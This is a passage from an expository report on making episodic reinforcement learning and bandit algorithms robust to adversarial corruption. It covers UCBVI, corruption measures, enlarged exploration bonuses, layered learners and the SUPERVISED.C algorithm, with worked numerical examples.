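# Turning reinforcement learning algorithms for i.i.d. environments into corruption-robust versions

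## Episodic reinforcement learning and the corruption model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its decisions by acting in an environment and observing the resulting rewards. Much of its theory consists of proofs that an algorithm forgoes no more than a certain amount of reward while learning. Nearly all of these proofs assume that the environment does not change, meaning that each time the learner takes a given action in a given situation, the reward and the next situation come from the same probability distributions, independently of earlier draws. Such draws are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

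Real data often violate the i.i.d. assumption slightly. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) mention click fraud in online advertising, patients in clinical trials who do not follow their prescriptions, and attacks on game-playing agents. They wanted algorithms that do about as well as the best existing ones on uncorrupted data and whose losses grow gradually with the amount of corruption. Good algorithms for the i.i.d. case already exist, so much of the work has gone into converting them. A general method for doing this is called a reduction.

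### States, actions, values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the learner observes a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on s and a. In the episodic version, the learner plays T episodes of H steps each, starting over after each one. An MDP with a finite number of states S and actions A is called tabular, because a table can describe it completely. The learner knows the states, the actions and H, but not the reward and transition probabilities, and it sees only the outcomes of the actions it takes.

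A small example is enough for most of what follows. Every episode has two steps and begins in a state called Start, where the learner can *wait* or *grab*. Waiting gives no reward and leads to a state called Good with probability 0.8, otherwise to a state called Bad. Grabbing gives a reward of 0.2 but leads to Good with probability only 0.3, otherwise to Bad. In the second step, the learner receives a reward of 1 in Good and 0 in Bad, whichever action it takes. The example therefore has H = 2 steps per episode, S = 3 states and A = 2 actions.

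A policy π assigns an action to every state and step, possibly at random. Its value V^π is the total reward it earns in an episode on average. The optimal value V*_h(s) is the most that any policy can expect from step h onwards, starting in s, and the Q-function Q*_h(s, a) is the same quantity when the learner must first take action a. The two determine each other backwards from the end of the episode, by the Bellman updates:

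V*_{H+1}(s) = 0

Q*_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) · V*_{h+1}(s')

V*_h(s) = max_a Q*_h(s, a)

Here r is the average reward and p is the transition probability. In the example, Good is worth 1 and Bad is worth 0 at the second step. At the first step, waiting is therefore worth 0.8 and grabbing is worth 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The best policy is to wait, even though grabbing gives a larger immediate reward. The gap between the two actions is 0.3.

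Regret is the total reward a learner loses over T episodes by not following the best policy. It equals the sum over t = 1, …, T of V* − V^{π_t}, where π_t is the policy in episode t. A learner that grabs in each of a million episodes has a regret of 300,000. No learner can have zero regret, because it must try both actions to find out which is better. The goal is regret that grows much more slowly than T, for example like √T, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

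### UCBVI, when nobody interferes

Most of the tabular conversions start from UCBVI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration, which Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It runs the Bellman updates on estimates in place of the unknown truth, and errs on the high side. Before each episode it goes through these steps:

1. It counts. N(s, a) is the number of past visits to the pair (s, a), and the share of those visits that ended in s' serves as the estimated transition probability p̂(s' | s, a). The average of the observed rewards serves as r̂(s, a).
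2. It computes a bonus b(s, a) of order H/√N(s, a), times a logarithmic factor.
3. It works backwards from step H to step 1. The upper bound for each pair is r̂(s, a) + Σ_{s'} p̂(s' | s, a) · V̄_{h+1}(s') + b(s, a), or H if that is smaller, and V̄_h(s) is the largest such bound among the actions in s.
4. It plays the action with the highest upper bound in every state it meets, and adds the new trajectory to its data.

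The average of N independent numbers between 0 and H typically differs from the true mean by roughly H/√N, so an estimate plus a bonus of that size is above the true value with high probability. Choosing the action with the highest upper bound is called optimism. It makes the learner explore without a separate instruction, since an action's upper bound can be high either because its estimated value is high or because the learner has little data on it.

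Suppose that in the example the learner has waited 16 times and reached Good 12 times, and has grabbed 4 times and reached Good twice. The bonus here is simply H/√N, with none at the last step, where the known rewards make it unnecessary. Waiting has the upper bound 0.75 + 2/4 = 1.25. Grabbing has 0.2 + 0.5 + 2/2 = 1.70, so the learner grabs, even though it estimates the value of grabbing at 0.70 and of waiting at 0.75. After five more grabs, one of which leads to Good, the bound for grabbing falls to 0.2 + 0.33 + 0.67 = 1.20 and the learner goes back to waiting.

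The real bonus is a good deal larger. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, tightened the constants of the original and arrived at 2HL/√N, where L = ln(5HSA · HT/δ) and δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. (The original had a 7 where they have a 2.) With that bonus, the regret is with probability 1 − δ at most

10e · H^{3/2} · L · √(SAT) + (8/3)e · H²S²AL².

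Azar and colleagues, like Lykouris and colleagues, use T for the number of steps, which is HT when T counts episodes, so their papers have H√(SAT) where this report has H^{3/2}√(SAT). The √(SAT) factor matters most in both versions. The bound describes how regret grows and should not be used to predict its size. In the two-step example with a million episodes and δ = 0.01, L is about 23 and the first term alone exceeds four million, more than three times the maximum possible total reward. Drago and colleagues tested UCBVI with the original bonus, the one with the 7, on random MDPs with three states and three actions. Its regret only began to grow more slowly when they ran it for a million episodes.

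Corruption interferes with one step of the proof, so an outline is useful. With high probability, every upper bound V̄ is at least V*, so the regret of an episode, V* − V^{π_t}, is at most V̄ − V^{π_t}. Because π_t attains V̄ in the learner's optimistic model, this difference consists only of the bonuses along the path and the errors in the estimated model, which the bonuses cover up to smaller terms. A state-action pair with N visits contributes bonuses of about H(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N), which is at most 2H√N. The learner makes HT visits in total across SA pairs, and the sum of the square roots is largest when every pair has the same number of visits. This gives a regret bound of order H · √(SA · HT), or H^{3/2}√(SAT).

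Replacing the crude range H in the bonus with the estimated variance of the next state's value reduces the leading term to H√(SAT), which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, each state counts as H different states and the rate becomes √(H³SAT). *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removed the remaining logarithms for large T by using a bonus whose logarithmic term shrinks as visits accumulate. The resulting estimates can fall slightly below the true values, so the analysis has to bound the shortfall.

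This analysis uses the i.i.d. assumption only to show that an average over past visits is within the bonus of the true value.

### An adversary who rewrites episodes

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, a fixed but unknown MDP, called the nominal MDP, generates every uncorrupted episode. Before each episode the learner commits to a policy, which may be randomised. An adversary sees this policy and the history of all earlier episodes, but not the outcome of the randomisation. It can then leave the episode alone or replace its MDP with any other that has the same states, actions and length. Both the rewards and the transitions may change, and differently at each step. The learner sees only its own trajectory and is not told which episodes are corrupted or how many will be. The corruption level C is the number of corrupted episodes.

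The two-step example shows how little corruption it takes to mislead UCBVI. Suppose the adversary sends the learner to Bad whenever it waits and does nothing when it grabs. After n corrupted episodes, the learner has never received a reward for waiting, so with the plain bonus H/√N its upper bound for waiting is 2/√n, which is 0.49 at n = 17. Grabbing is truly worth 0.5, and its upper bound stays above that because the data on grabbing are clean and the bonus is designed to keep the bound above the true value. The learner therefore never waits again. The adversary can stop after 17 corrupted episodes, and the learner still loses 0.3 in every later episode.

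With the full bonus of Drago and colleagues, the same attack needs up to about 34,500 corrupted episodes out of a million, and the regret is still roughly 290,000. The difference between 17 and 34,500 comes entirely from slack in the bonus, which research on the i.i.d. case has been removing since 2017.

A point about the definition of regret needs settling. In a corrupted episode the best policy may be a different one, and one could measure the learner against that. Lykouris and colleagues in fact define regret in this way, comparing the learner in every episode with the best policy for that episode's actual MDP, M_t:

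Σ_t [ max_π V^{M_t, π} − V^{M_t, π_t} ].

They then replace this regret with the nominal regret, Σ_t [V* − V^{π_t}], which changes the total by at most CH. In an episode without corruption, M_t is the nominal MDP, so the two regrets have the same term. In a corrupted episode, both terms lie between 0 and H, because the total reward of an episode does, so they differ by at most H. The bound follows because C episodes are corrupted.

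Suppose the adversary in the example goes further in one episode and makes grabbing always lead to Good. In that episode, grabbing is worth 1.2 and waiting is worth 0. A learner that waits has a regret of 0 against the nominal MDP and 1.2 against the actual MDP, which is less than H = 2.

No algorithm can avoid a loss of order CH against the actual MDPs. Lykouris and colleagues show this with an MDP in which actions do not influence the transitions, so each step is a separate choice. In each corrupted episode, the adversary sets the reward to zero for every action except the one the learner is least likely to take. The learner takes that action with probability at most 1/A, so it misses at least half of the available reward, or at least CH/2 over C episodes. A one-step MDP with a single state is a multi-armed bandit, and for bandits *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024)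 shows analogously that regret on the raw rewards and regret on the corrupted ones differ by at most 2C.

So the choice of benchmark hardly matters for a bound that already contains a term of order CH, but it does matter for smaller bounds. According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026), regret against the nominal MDP can be bounded by √T plus the reward corruption plus the transition corruption, ignoring other factors. Jin and colleagues (2023) removed the reward term by competing against the corrupted model. Wei, Dann and Zimmert, whose definitions come next, use the nominal regret.

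### How much corruption

Counting episodes treats a reward that is off by a hair and a wholesale replacement of the MDP as the same thing. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give every episode a magnitude c_t. They divide all rewards by H, so that an episode pays at most 1 in total, and compare one Bellman update in the nominal MDP with the same update in the corrupted one:

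c_t = H · max_{s, a} max_V | r(s, a) + Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a)V(s') − r_t(s, a) − Σ_{s'} p_t(s' | s, a)V(s') |,

where V ranges over all functions from states to numbers between 0 and 1. The factor H is there because an error can recur at each of the H steps. Take the adversary who sends every waiting learner to Bad. The probability of reaching Good after waiting falls from 0.8 to 0, the worst V is 1 in Good and 0 in Bad, and c_t = 2 · 0.8 = 1.6. The actual damage to the policy that waits is smaller. Its value drops by 0.8, or by 0.4 after the division by H. So c_t is an upper bound on the harm, and sometimes a loose one.

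They add the magnitudes up in two ways:

C^a = Σ_t c_t

C^r = √(T · Σ_t c_t²)

The letters stand for arithmetic mean and root mean square, as each quantity is T times that mean of the c_t. C^a is never larger than C^r, and the two agree only if the corruption is the same in every episode. In the following table T is a million, and a full corruption counts as c_t = 1 to keep the numbers round. (In the units of Wei and colleagues it can be as much as H + 1, which they round up to 2H.)

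| Pattern of corruption | Corrupted episodes | C^a | C^r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes, c_t = 1 in each | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 episodes, c_t = 0.01 in each | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| every episode, c_t = 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

C^r is √(10⁶ · 100 · 1²) = 10,000 for the first row and √(10⁶ · 10⁶ · 10⁻⁸) = 100 for the last.

Learning without corruption gives a regret of order √T = 1,000. With corruption, a regret of order √T + C^a comes to 1,100 in all three cases, while a regret of order √T + C^r comes to 11,000 in the first case and 1,100 in the last. A bound containing C^r is therefore much weaker against a few heavily corrupted episodes than against a small persistent error, which is a drawback when the corruption comes from an attacker. C^r is still useful because it also covers the case where the corruption comes from the learner's own inexact model. A bound in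 terms of the number of corrupted episodes is useless in the last case, where every episode is corrupted.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measure the corruption of rewards and transitions separately. For rewards, they sum the largest change in any average reward at each step of an episode. For transitions, they sum the largest change in any transition distribution at each step, measured as the total absolute difference of the probabilities. Their C^r denotes the corruption of the rewards, not a root mean square. *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021) instead counts corrupted episodes and assumes that the learner knows the number. An algorithm like this, which is robust if given an upper bound on the corruption, is called a known-budget algorithm.

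### Who moves first

How much an adversary can do with a given budget depends on whether it acts before or after the learner's random choice. The clearest definitions come from work on linear bandits, where an action is a vector of features and its average reward is a linear function of them. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) defines a weak adversary as one that fixes the corruption of a round before seeing the action, and a strong adversary as one that fixes it afterwards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) also lets the strong adversary see the uncorrupted reward. In *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), the weak adversary may know the learner's policy and the whole past, and lacks only the learner's current random choice.

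Liu and colleagues show that this difference in timing can be expressed as a difference in how corruption is counted. Every adversary is treated as planning, before the learner's action is drawn, how much it would corrupt each action. Counting the largest corruption in the plan corresponds to the weak adversary, and counting only the corruption of the action actually taken corresponds to the strong one. If a learner picks uniformly among ten actions and an adversary wants to spoil one of them completely, the adversary uses 1 unit of its budget in every round under the first count. Under the second, it uses 1 unit in about every tenth round, so the same budget lasts ten times as long.

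By this standard, the adversary of Lykouris and colleagues is weak, since it sees the distribution over policies but not the policy that the learner draws. The adversary of Chen and colleagues is also weak, because it chooses each episode's model from the history alone. The c_t of Wei and colleagues, which takes a maximum over all states and actions, measures corruption for a weak adversary. A strong adversary hurts the learner more, at least in some settings.

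### Two neighbouring problems

An older line of research, on adversarial MDPs, lets the adversary choose the rewards in every episode but keeps the transitions fixed. The regret bounds are almost as good as for fixed rewards, even though the adversary can act in every episode rather than occasionally. Schlisselberg and colleagues explain that this is possible because, with fixed transitions, a policy visits each state with the same frequency in every episode. Its total reward is then these fixed frequencies multiplied by the changing rewards, and the learner can optimise over the frequencies. If the adversary can also change the transitions, the frequencies vary between episodes and the method loses the fixed quantity it relies on.

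This limitation is at least partly inherent in the problem. Tian and colleagues (2021) and Liu and colleagues (2022) proved that regret must grow exponentially with the episode length H if the transitions may be adversarial in every episode and the learner sees only its own trajectories. The corruption model avoids this impossibility by limiting the total corruption. However, if even one state is corrupted in every episode, such as a compromised router in a network, the total corruption is proportional to T and the guarantees become vacuous. Schlisselberg and colleagues propose a different model for this case, in which the transitions are adversarial at a few fixed steps of each episode and the regret is exponential only in the number of those steps.

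The other related setting is non-stationary reinforcement learning, where the environment drifts or switches and the learner should adapt to the changes. Dynamic regret, the usual measure there, compares the learner with a policy that also changes over time. As Lykouris and colleagues note, corruption is formally a special case, because each corrupted episode is two switches, one away from the nominal MDP and one back. General methods for L switches have regret of order √(LT). For 100 isolated corrupted episodes in a million, L is 200 and √(LT) is about 14,000, compared with 1,100 for a bound of the form √T + C, ignoring all other factors. A learner that tries to follow every change adapts to corrupted episodes when it would do better to disregard them.

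### What counts as a reduction

Methods for making a reinforcement learning algorithm robust to corruption differ in what they require of the original algorithm. At one extreme, Lykouris and colleagues modify UCBVI itself. They run several copies on different random portions of the data, change the bonuses, and make the copies restrict one another's choice of actions. The scheme and much of the analysis carry over to linear MDPs, whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, once the estimates and bonuses are replaced with those of a linear algorithm. But applying the scheme requires access to the algorithm's internals, and the algorithm must compute upper bounds on values and use bonuses that can be enlarged.

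Chen and colleagues take an intermediate approach, with a main procedure that eliminates policies and a replaceable subroutine that explores. Any replacement must satisfy a fairly specific guarantee. Their own subroutine either returns accurate estimates of the values of all policies or reports failure, and it may report failure only if the corruption of the transitions has exceeded a threshold.

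Wei and colleagues treat the base algorithm as a true black box, so its internal workings don't matter. Their procedure gives the algorithm the number of episodes T, a failure probability δ and a guess θ at the corruption level. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's regret after t episodes be at most some known function R(t, θ), as long as the corruption so far has not exceeded θ.

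An algorithm that meets the black box's requirement is already robust when given the right θ, but plain UCBVI is not robust, as the 17 episodes above show. The black box removes the need to know the corruption level. Turning an i.i.d. algorithm into a robust one therefore takes two stages, and the first, which turns UCBVI into a known-budget algorithm, still requires changing the bonus by hand.

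## Enlarging the exploration bonus when the corruption level is known

Efficient learners settle on an action after seeing little data, which is why the adversary needed only 17 episodes to make UCBVI stop choosing to wait. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) demonstrated the problem for multi-armed bandits, whose K actions are called arms.

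### How a few corrupted pulls defeat an optimistic learner

Suppose there are two arms, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The better arm gives a 1 with probability 0.8 and the worse arm with probability 0.5. The learner always pulls the arm with the highest upper bound, which is the arm's average reward so far plus √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times that arm has been pulled. Without corruption, the learner pulls the worse arm about 307 times in a million rounds and loses about 92 in total reward compared with always pulling the better arm.

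Now an adversary sets the reward to 0 whenever the learner pulls the better arm. After n pulls, that arm's average is 0 and its upper bound is √(2 ln T / n). The data on the worse arm are clean, so with probability at least 1 − 1/T³, its upper bound stays above 0.5 for all T rounds. Once n exceeds 8 ln T, the better arm's bound is below 0.5 and the learner never pulls it again. This takes 111 corrupted pulls if T is a million and 166 if T is a billion. The adversary can then stop, and the learner still loses 0.3 in every remaining round, for a total of nearly 300,000 if T is a million and nearly 300 million if T is a billion.

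Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme analyze active arm elimination, which they regard as another way of presenting the upper-confidence rule. The algorithm pulls the remaining arms in turn, keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward, and permanently drops an arm when its whole interval lies below another arm's. An adversary who corrupts the first O(log T) rounds can make the algorithm drop the best arm, and it cannot correct the mistake because it collects no more data on that arm.

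Such a small amount of corruption is enough because a learner with logarithmic regret can pull an arm with gap Δ only about log T / Δ² times, and it estimates that arm's reward from those pulls alone. The learner also doesn't randomise, so even a weak adversary knows which arm comes next and can corrupt only those pulls.

One could withstand this attack by switching to an algorithm designed for fully adversarial rewards. But *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) points out that such algorithms often have much weaker guarantees than the logarithmic regret available in the i.i.d. case. No comparable algorithm exists for MDPs with corrupted transitions.

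### The repair for bandits

If the learner knows an upper bound C on the total corruption, there is a simple remedy. Here C is a sum of magnitudes: in each round, take the largest change to any arm's reward, and add these up over the rounds. The sum of an arm's n observed rewards is then off by at most C and its average by at most C/n. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme widen the confidence intervals by this amount:

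width(n) = √(ln(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean of every arm lies within this width of its observed average, so the learner never drops the best arm. It drops a worse arm once both terms are small compared with the gap Δ. The first term requires on the order of ln(KT/δ)/Δ² pulls and the second on the order of C/Δ. Each pull costs Δ, so the arm adds regret of order ln(KT/δ)/Δ + C. (Their theorem has C/Δ in place of C, but they remark later that the gap can be left out.)

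In the example, adding 111/n to both upper bounds raises the number of pulls of the worse arm from 307 to at most about 890. The learner loses around 270 units of reward, compared with nearly 300,000 without this addition.

### Comparing the data with an idealised copy

In an MDP, a corrupted transition also changes where the learner goes next, and therefore which states its later data come from. To handle this, Lykouris and colleagues use an imaginary second data set that nobody could compute but that only the proof needs.

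The idealised data set contains every state-action pair the learner visited. For uncorrupted episodes, it also contains the outcomes the learner saw. For each step of a corrupted episode, it instead contains the true average reward r(s, a) and a next state drawn afresh from the nominal probabilities p(· | s, a). The following entry still starts from the state the learner actually reached, even if the new draw gave a different one.

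The adversary can therefore steer the learner to any pair, but it cannot influence the outcomes recorded there in the idealised data. Given the past, each recorded outcome has the nominal distribution. The usual concentration argument requires only this, so with high probability the idealised averages are within the ordinary bonus of the true values.

The real data and the idealised data differ in at most CH steps, where C now counts corrupted episodes. UCBVI's estimate for a pair is an average, over N visits, of the reward plus the value of the next state. Replacing one outcome changes the sum by at most H, because the reward changes by at most 1 and the optimal value of the next state by at most H − 1. The average therefore moves by at most CH · H/N = CH²/N, and for every pair and step

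| r̂(s, a) + Σ_{s'} p̂(s' | s, a) V*_{h+1}(s') − Q*_h(s, a) | ≤ 2H √(2 ln(64SAH³T²/δ) / N) + CH²/N.

For a budget θ that is at least C, the enlarged bonus is

b(s, a) = min{ H, 2H √(2 ln(64SAH³T²/δ) / N) + θH²/N }.

The rest of UCBVI is unchanged. Optimism follows by backward induction from the last step. Suppose that V̄_{h+1} is at least V*_{h+1} in every state. Since the estimated probabilities p̂ are never negative, replacing V̄_{h+1} with V*_{h+1} in the learner's update cannot increase the result. By the inequality above, the result with this replacement, including the bonus, is still at least Q*_h(s, a). So V̄_h is at least V*_h in every state.

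In the two-step example, waiting had an upper bound of 0.49 after 17 corrupted episodes. With θ = 17, the extra term is 17 · 4/17 = 4, which raises the bound to its cap of 2, so the learner waits again. An extra term of 17/N would be enough here, instead of the formula's 68/N, because the learner passes through Start only once per episode and the next state is worth at most 1.

The argument also works when corruption is measured by magnitude. If rewards are scaled as in Wei and colleagues, so that an episode's total reward is at most 1, corruption of magnitude c_t changes the expected result of any single update by at most c_t/H. A state-action pair can occur at most H times in an episode, so the average over N visits shifts by at most C^a/N, in addition to the ordinary noise. An extra bonus of θ/N, with θ at least C^a, is enough to cover this shift.

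### What the extra bonus costs

As in the i.i.d. proof, the regret is at most the sum of the bonuses along the learner's path, up to the errors in its model. The extra term contributes θH²/n at the n-th visit to a pair. For roughly the first θH visits the cap of H applies, and the learner treats the pair as if it had no data on it at all. After that the contributions shrink like 1/n. Their sum over N visits is at most θH²(1 + ln N), whereas the ordinary bonuses, which shrink like 1/√n, add up to order √N. Over all SA pairs, the extra cost is at most

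SA · θH² · (1 + ln(HT)).

The corruption therefore adds to the √T term rather than multiplying it. This depends on the corruption's effect on tabular estimates shrinking as 1/N. In linear problems, enlarging the bonus in the same way can add regret on the order of θ√(dT). The factor SA appears because the learner doesn't know which state-action pairs the adversary will corrupt, so it protects every pair against the full corruption budget, even though the adversary can use that budget only once.

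The model errors need a little more care because the learner applies its estimate p̂ to upper bounds V̄ that it computed from the same data. A bound that holds for all value functions simultaneously would be larger by a factor of √S. Azar and colleagues avoid this by splitting V̄ into V* and the difference V̄ − V*. The ordinary bonus covers the error from V*, which is a fixed function. The difference contributes a product of two errors that both shrink as data accumulate, and over the whole run this adds only about S²A, up to factors of H and logarithms. Lykouris and colleagues could reuse this split because corruption changes the estimate by at most CH²/N for any value function.

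Wei and colleagues quote the resulting guarantee for this robust variant of UCBVI. With high probability, its regret after t episodes is at most

R(t, θ) = poly(H, ln(SAT/δ)) · (√(SAt) + S²A + SAθ)

for every t at which the corruption so far, measured by C^a, has not exceeded θ. The factor poly(H, ln(SAT/δ)) stands for some power of H and of the logarithm.

For an MDP with S = 10 states, A = 5 actions and T = 10⁶ episodes, the first term of the regret bound is √(50 · 10⁶), or about 7,070, and the second is 500, ignoring H and the logarithms. Each unit of the corruption budget θ adds 50. Setting θ = √(T/(SA)), or about 141, therefore adds another 7,070, for a total of about 14,600, compared with about 7,600 for plain UCBVI. This nearly doubles the bound but does not change its order.

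This learner does not need to know C, because its guarantee holds whenever the adversary corrupts at most 141 episodes. Lykouris and colleagues concede that, in the worst case, their far more elaborate algorithm for unknown corruption has no advantage over this fixed budget. That algorithm's bound multiplies √(SAT) by C, which gives about 70,000 at C = 10. The fixed budget gives up logarithmic regret in problems with large gaps, since keeping it would require θ to be at most about ln T, or 14.

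With more corruption, the learner has to know roughly how much there is. If it sets θ = C, its regret is of order √T + C, ignoring S, A, H and logarithms. In *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP*, Wu and colleagues (2021) designed an algorithm for tabular MDPs with a known corruption budget and proved a lower bound. According to Wei and colleagues, the regret of that algorithm grows optimally with the amount of corruption, and √T + C matches the lower bound. A learner that knows C can therefore achieve the best possible dependence on T and C.

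The robust UCBVI regret bound is still useful only when corruption is limited. In the MDP with ten states and five actions, 1,000 corrupted episodes give a bound of about 57,600, or 0.06 per episode. With 20,000 corrupted episodes, 2% of the total, the extra term alone is a million. The reward per episode is at most 1 in these units, so regret over the million episodes could not exceed a million even without the bound.

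### Budgets that are too low or too high

The two-step example shows the effect of a wrong budget. The extra term is 4θ/N, since H = 2, and the ordinary bonus is again 2/√N. The second and third columns of the table assume no corruption and that all averages equal their true values. The last column gives the largest number of episodes that an adversary who sends every waiting learner to Bad must corrupt before the learner permanently stops waiting.

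| Budget θ | Grabs in a million clean episodes | Regret from these grabs | Corrupted episodes needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 13 | 17 |
| 10 | 234 | 70 | 125 |
| 141 | 2,170 | 650 | 1,271 |
| 1,000 | 13,800 | 4,150 | 8,366 |
| 10,000 | 117,000 | 35,100 | 81,140 |

Setting the corruption budget too high increases regret even when there is no corruption, because the larger bonus makes the learner keep exploring. The added regret grows almost in proportion to θ.

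If the budget is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. This example has some margin, since the last column is always more than eight times θ. H² is larger than necessary, which accounts for a factor of four. The other factor of two arises because the adversary only has to push the bound for waiting down to 0.5, and an extra term of 4θ/N is still that large at N = 8θ. Beyond this margin, the learner's performance collapses. With θ = 141 and 1,271 corrupted episodes, it grabs in all the other episodes and loses about 299,600, which is hardly better than plain UCBVI after 17 corrupted episodes.

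As Wei and colleagues note, a single fixed budget is risky whether it is too large or too small, but setting it too small is the greater risk. Doubling the budget at most doubles the SAθ term, while with too small a budget the learner can lose almost everything it could have gained. When C is known only roughly, it is therefore safer to overestimate it.

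## Running layered learners on random subsets of episodes

A learner that does not know C can instead keep part of its data nearly clean. Suppose it sets aside each episode with probability 1/128, using a random draw that the adversary cannot see in advance. Out of a million episodes, it sets aside about 7,800. If the adversary corrupts 100 of the million, the set-aside episodes include 100/128, or 0.78, corrupted ones on average. They include none in 46% of runs, and five or more in only about one run in a thousand. An algorithm that learns from the set-aside episodes alone therefore needs protection against only a handful of corrupted ones.

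But it also learns 128 times more slowly. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme get around this slowdown in bandits by running fast, fragile algorithms alongside slow, robust ones and having the robust ones correct the fragile ones.

### Layers for bandits

They begin with a known C, which in their paper is a sum of magnitudes, and run two copies of active arm elimination. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise, and each copy keeps its own averages. The fast copy has ordinary confidence intervals. The slow copy receives at most one unit of corruption on average, and with probability 1 − δ it receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units, which is 7.6 for δ = 0.01. The rounds are not independent because the adversary can react to earlier ones, so the proof uses a concentration inequality for martingales. Widening the slow copy's intervals by a term of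 order (log T)/n covers this corruption.

When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy has to drop it too. If the fast copy has no arms left, because it had already dropped the good one by mistake, the learner plays any arm still active in the slow copy.

On clean data, this pair has the ordinary logarithmic regret, up to a constant. This improves on widening the intervals by C/n, which adds regret proportional to C even if the adversary never acts. On corrupted data, the pair can do worse than widening the intervals, because its bound for each arm is of order KC · ln²(KT/δ)/Δ.

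When C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies, called layers, and picks layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. All layers use the same intervals, which include the logarithmic extra term. The following table assumes that the adversary fully corrupts 100 of a million rounds.

| Layer | Probability | Rounds | Expected corrupted rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 500,000 | 50 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 62,500 | 6.25 |
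| 6 | 1/64 | 15,625 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 7,813 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 977 | 0.10 |

Layer 7 is the first for which 2^ℓ is at least C, and the intervals of layers 7 and above are valid with high probability. When a layer drops an arm, all lower layers drop it too, but higher layers keep it. A mistake in layer 3 therefore cannot affect layer 7.

For the two arms with average rewards 0.8 and 0.5, and with δ = 0.01, the intervals in the theorem have width √(23.5/n) + 23.5/n. If the averages in layer 7 match the true values, it drops the worse arm after pulling each arm about 1,340 times. The learner uses layer 7 in one round out of 128, so this takes about 343,000 rounds. If the adversary has made layers 1 to 6 drop the better arm, the learner pulls the worse one in nearly all of these rounds and loses up to 103,000. With intervals this wide, 100 corrupted rounds would not be enough to do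 that, but the proof covers that case. For C = 10, layer 4 is robust enough and drops the worse arm after only about 43,000 rounds, so the loss is at most 12,900.

The loss grows in proportion to C even though layer 7 receives hardly any corruption. What grows is the time that passes before the learner has used a sufficiently robust layer often enough. Up to a constant, the regret bound is

Σ_a [ KC · ln(KT/δ) + ln T ] · ln(KT/δ) / Δ(a),

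where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms and Δ(a) is the gap of arm a. The ln T is there because each of the log₂ T layers has to learn separately. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme also show that C can be smaller than the total. For each arm a, it is enough to count the corruption of that arm or of the best arm, whichever is larger.

This requires a weak adversary, one that must act before seeing which layer the learner has chosen. Otherwise, the adversary could concentrate all its corruption in the episodes that use layer 7.

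### Why uniform elimination fails in MDPs

Each bandit layer cycles through the arms it has not yet ruled out. In an MDP, the analogous learner chooses uniformly among the actions that are still plausible in the current state. Lykouris and colleagues prove that this learner can have linear regret for a number of episodes exponential in H, even without corruption.

Their example is a combination lock with states x₁, …, x_H and a dead end that the learner cannot leave. In each state x_h, action 1 leads to x_{h+1} and every other action leads to the dead end. The only reward is 1, for taking action 1 in x_H, so the learner must choose action 1 at every step of an episode to earn anything.

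The proof compares this lock with a second MDP that has the same transitions but no reward. Every action is optimal in the second MDP, so a learner with valid confidence bounds must not eliminate any. Until the learner has played the whole combination once, its data have the same distribution in both MDPs, so it eliminates nothing in the real lock either and plays the combination with probability A^−H per episode. Lykouris and colleagues conclude that if the learner's bounds are valid with probability at least 1/2, its expected regret is at least T/8 for every T up to A^H/4.

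With five actions and ten steps, A^H/4 is about 2.4 million. Over a million episodes, the learner loses at least 125,000 of a possible million in expectation. This does not happen in bandits, because a uniform choice reaches every remaining arm with probability at least 1/A.

UCBVI can solve the lock because its bonuses propagate backwards. When it has found x₂ but has little data on it, the upper bound there is high. This raises the upper bound of action 1 in x₁, so UCBVI returns to x₂. Each layer should therefore be optimistic. But an optimistic algorithm stops choosing an action when another has a higher upper bound, which does not prove that the first action is bad, so it has nothing to pass on to a less robust layer. To eliminate actions, it also needs lower bounds.

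Optimistic layers have a further problem, which Lykouris and colleagues call trajectory mismatch. Suppose grabbing in the two-step example led to a new state, Market, with a good action and a bad one. A robust layer stops grabbing once the upper bound for grabbing falls just below the one for waiting. At that point the lower bound for waiting may still be well below the upper bound for grabbing, so the layer cannot rule grabbing out. A fragile layer with corrupted data may keep grabbing and keep choosing the bad action in Market. The robust layer has little data on Market, and it will get little more if it controls its own episodes from start to finish.

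### How SUPERVISED.C runs an episode

Lykouris and colleagues call their algorithm SUPERVISED.C, for supervised value iteration with corruptions. They released it for tabular MDPs in 2019, added linear MDPs in 2020 and published it in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2025. In the journal version, they still present it as a way to avoid trajectory mismatch and the exponential regret of naive elimination.

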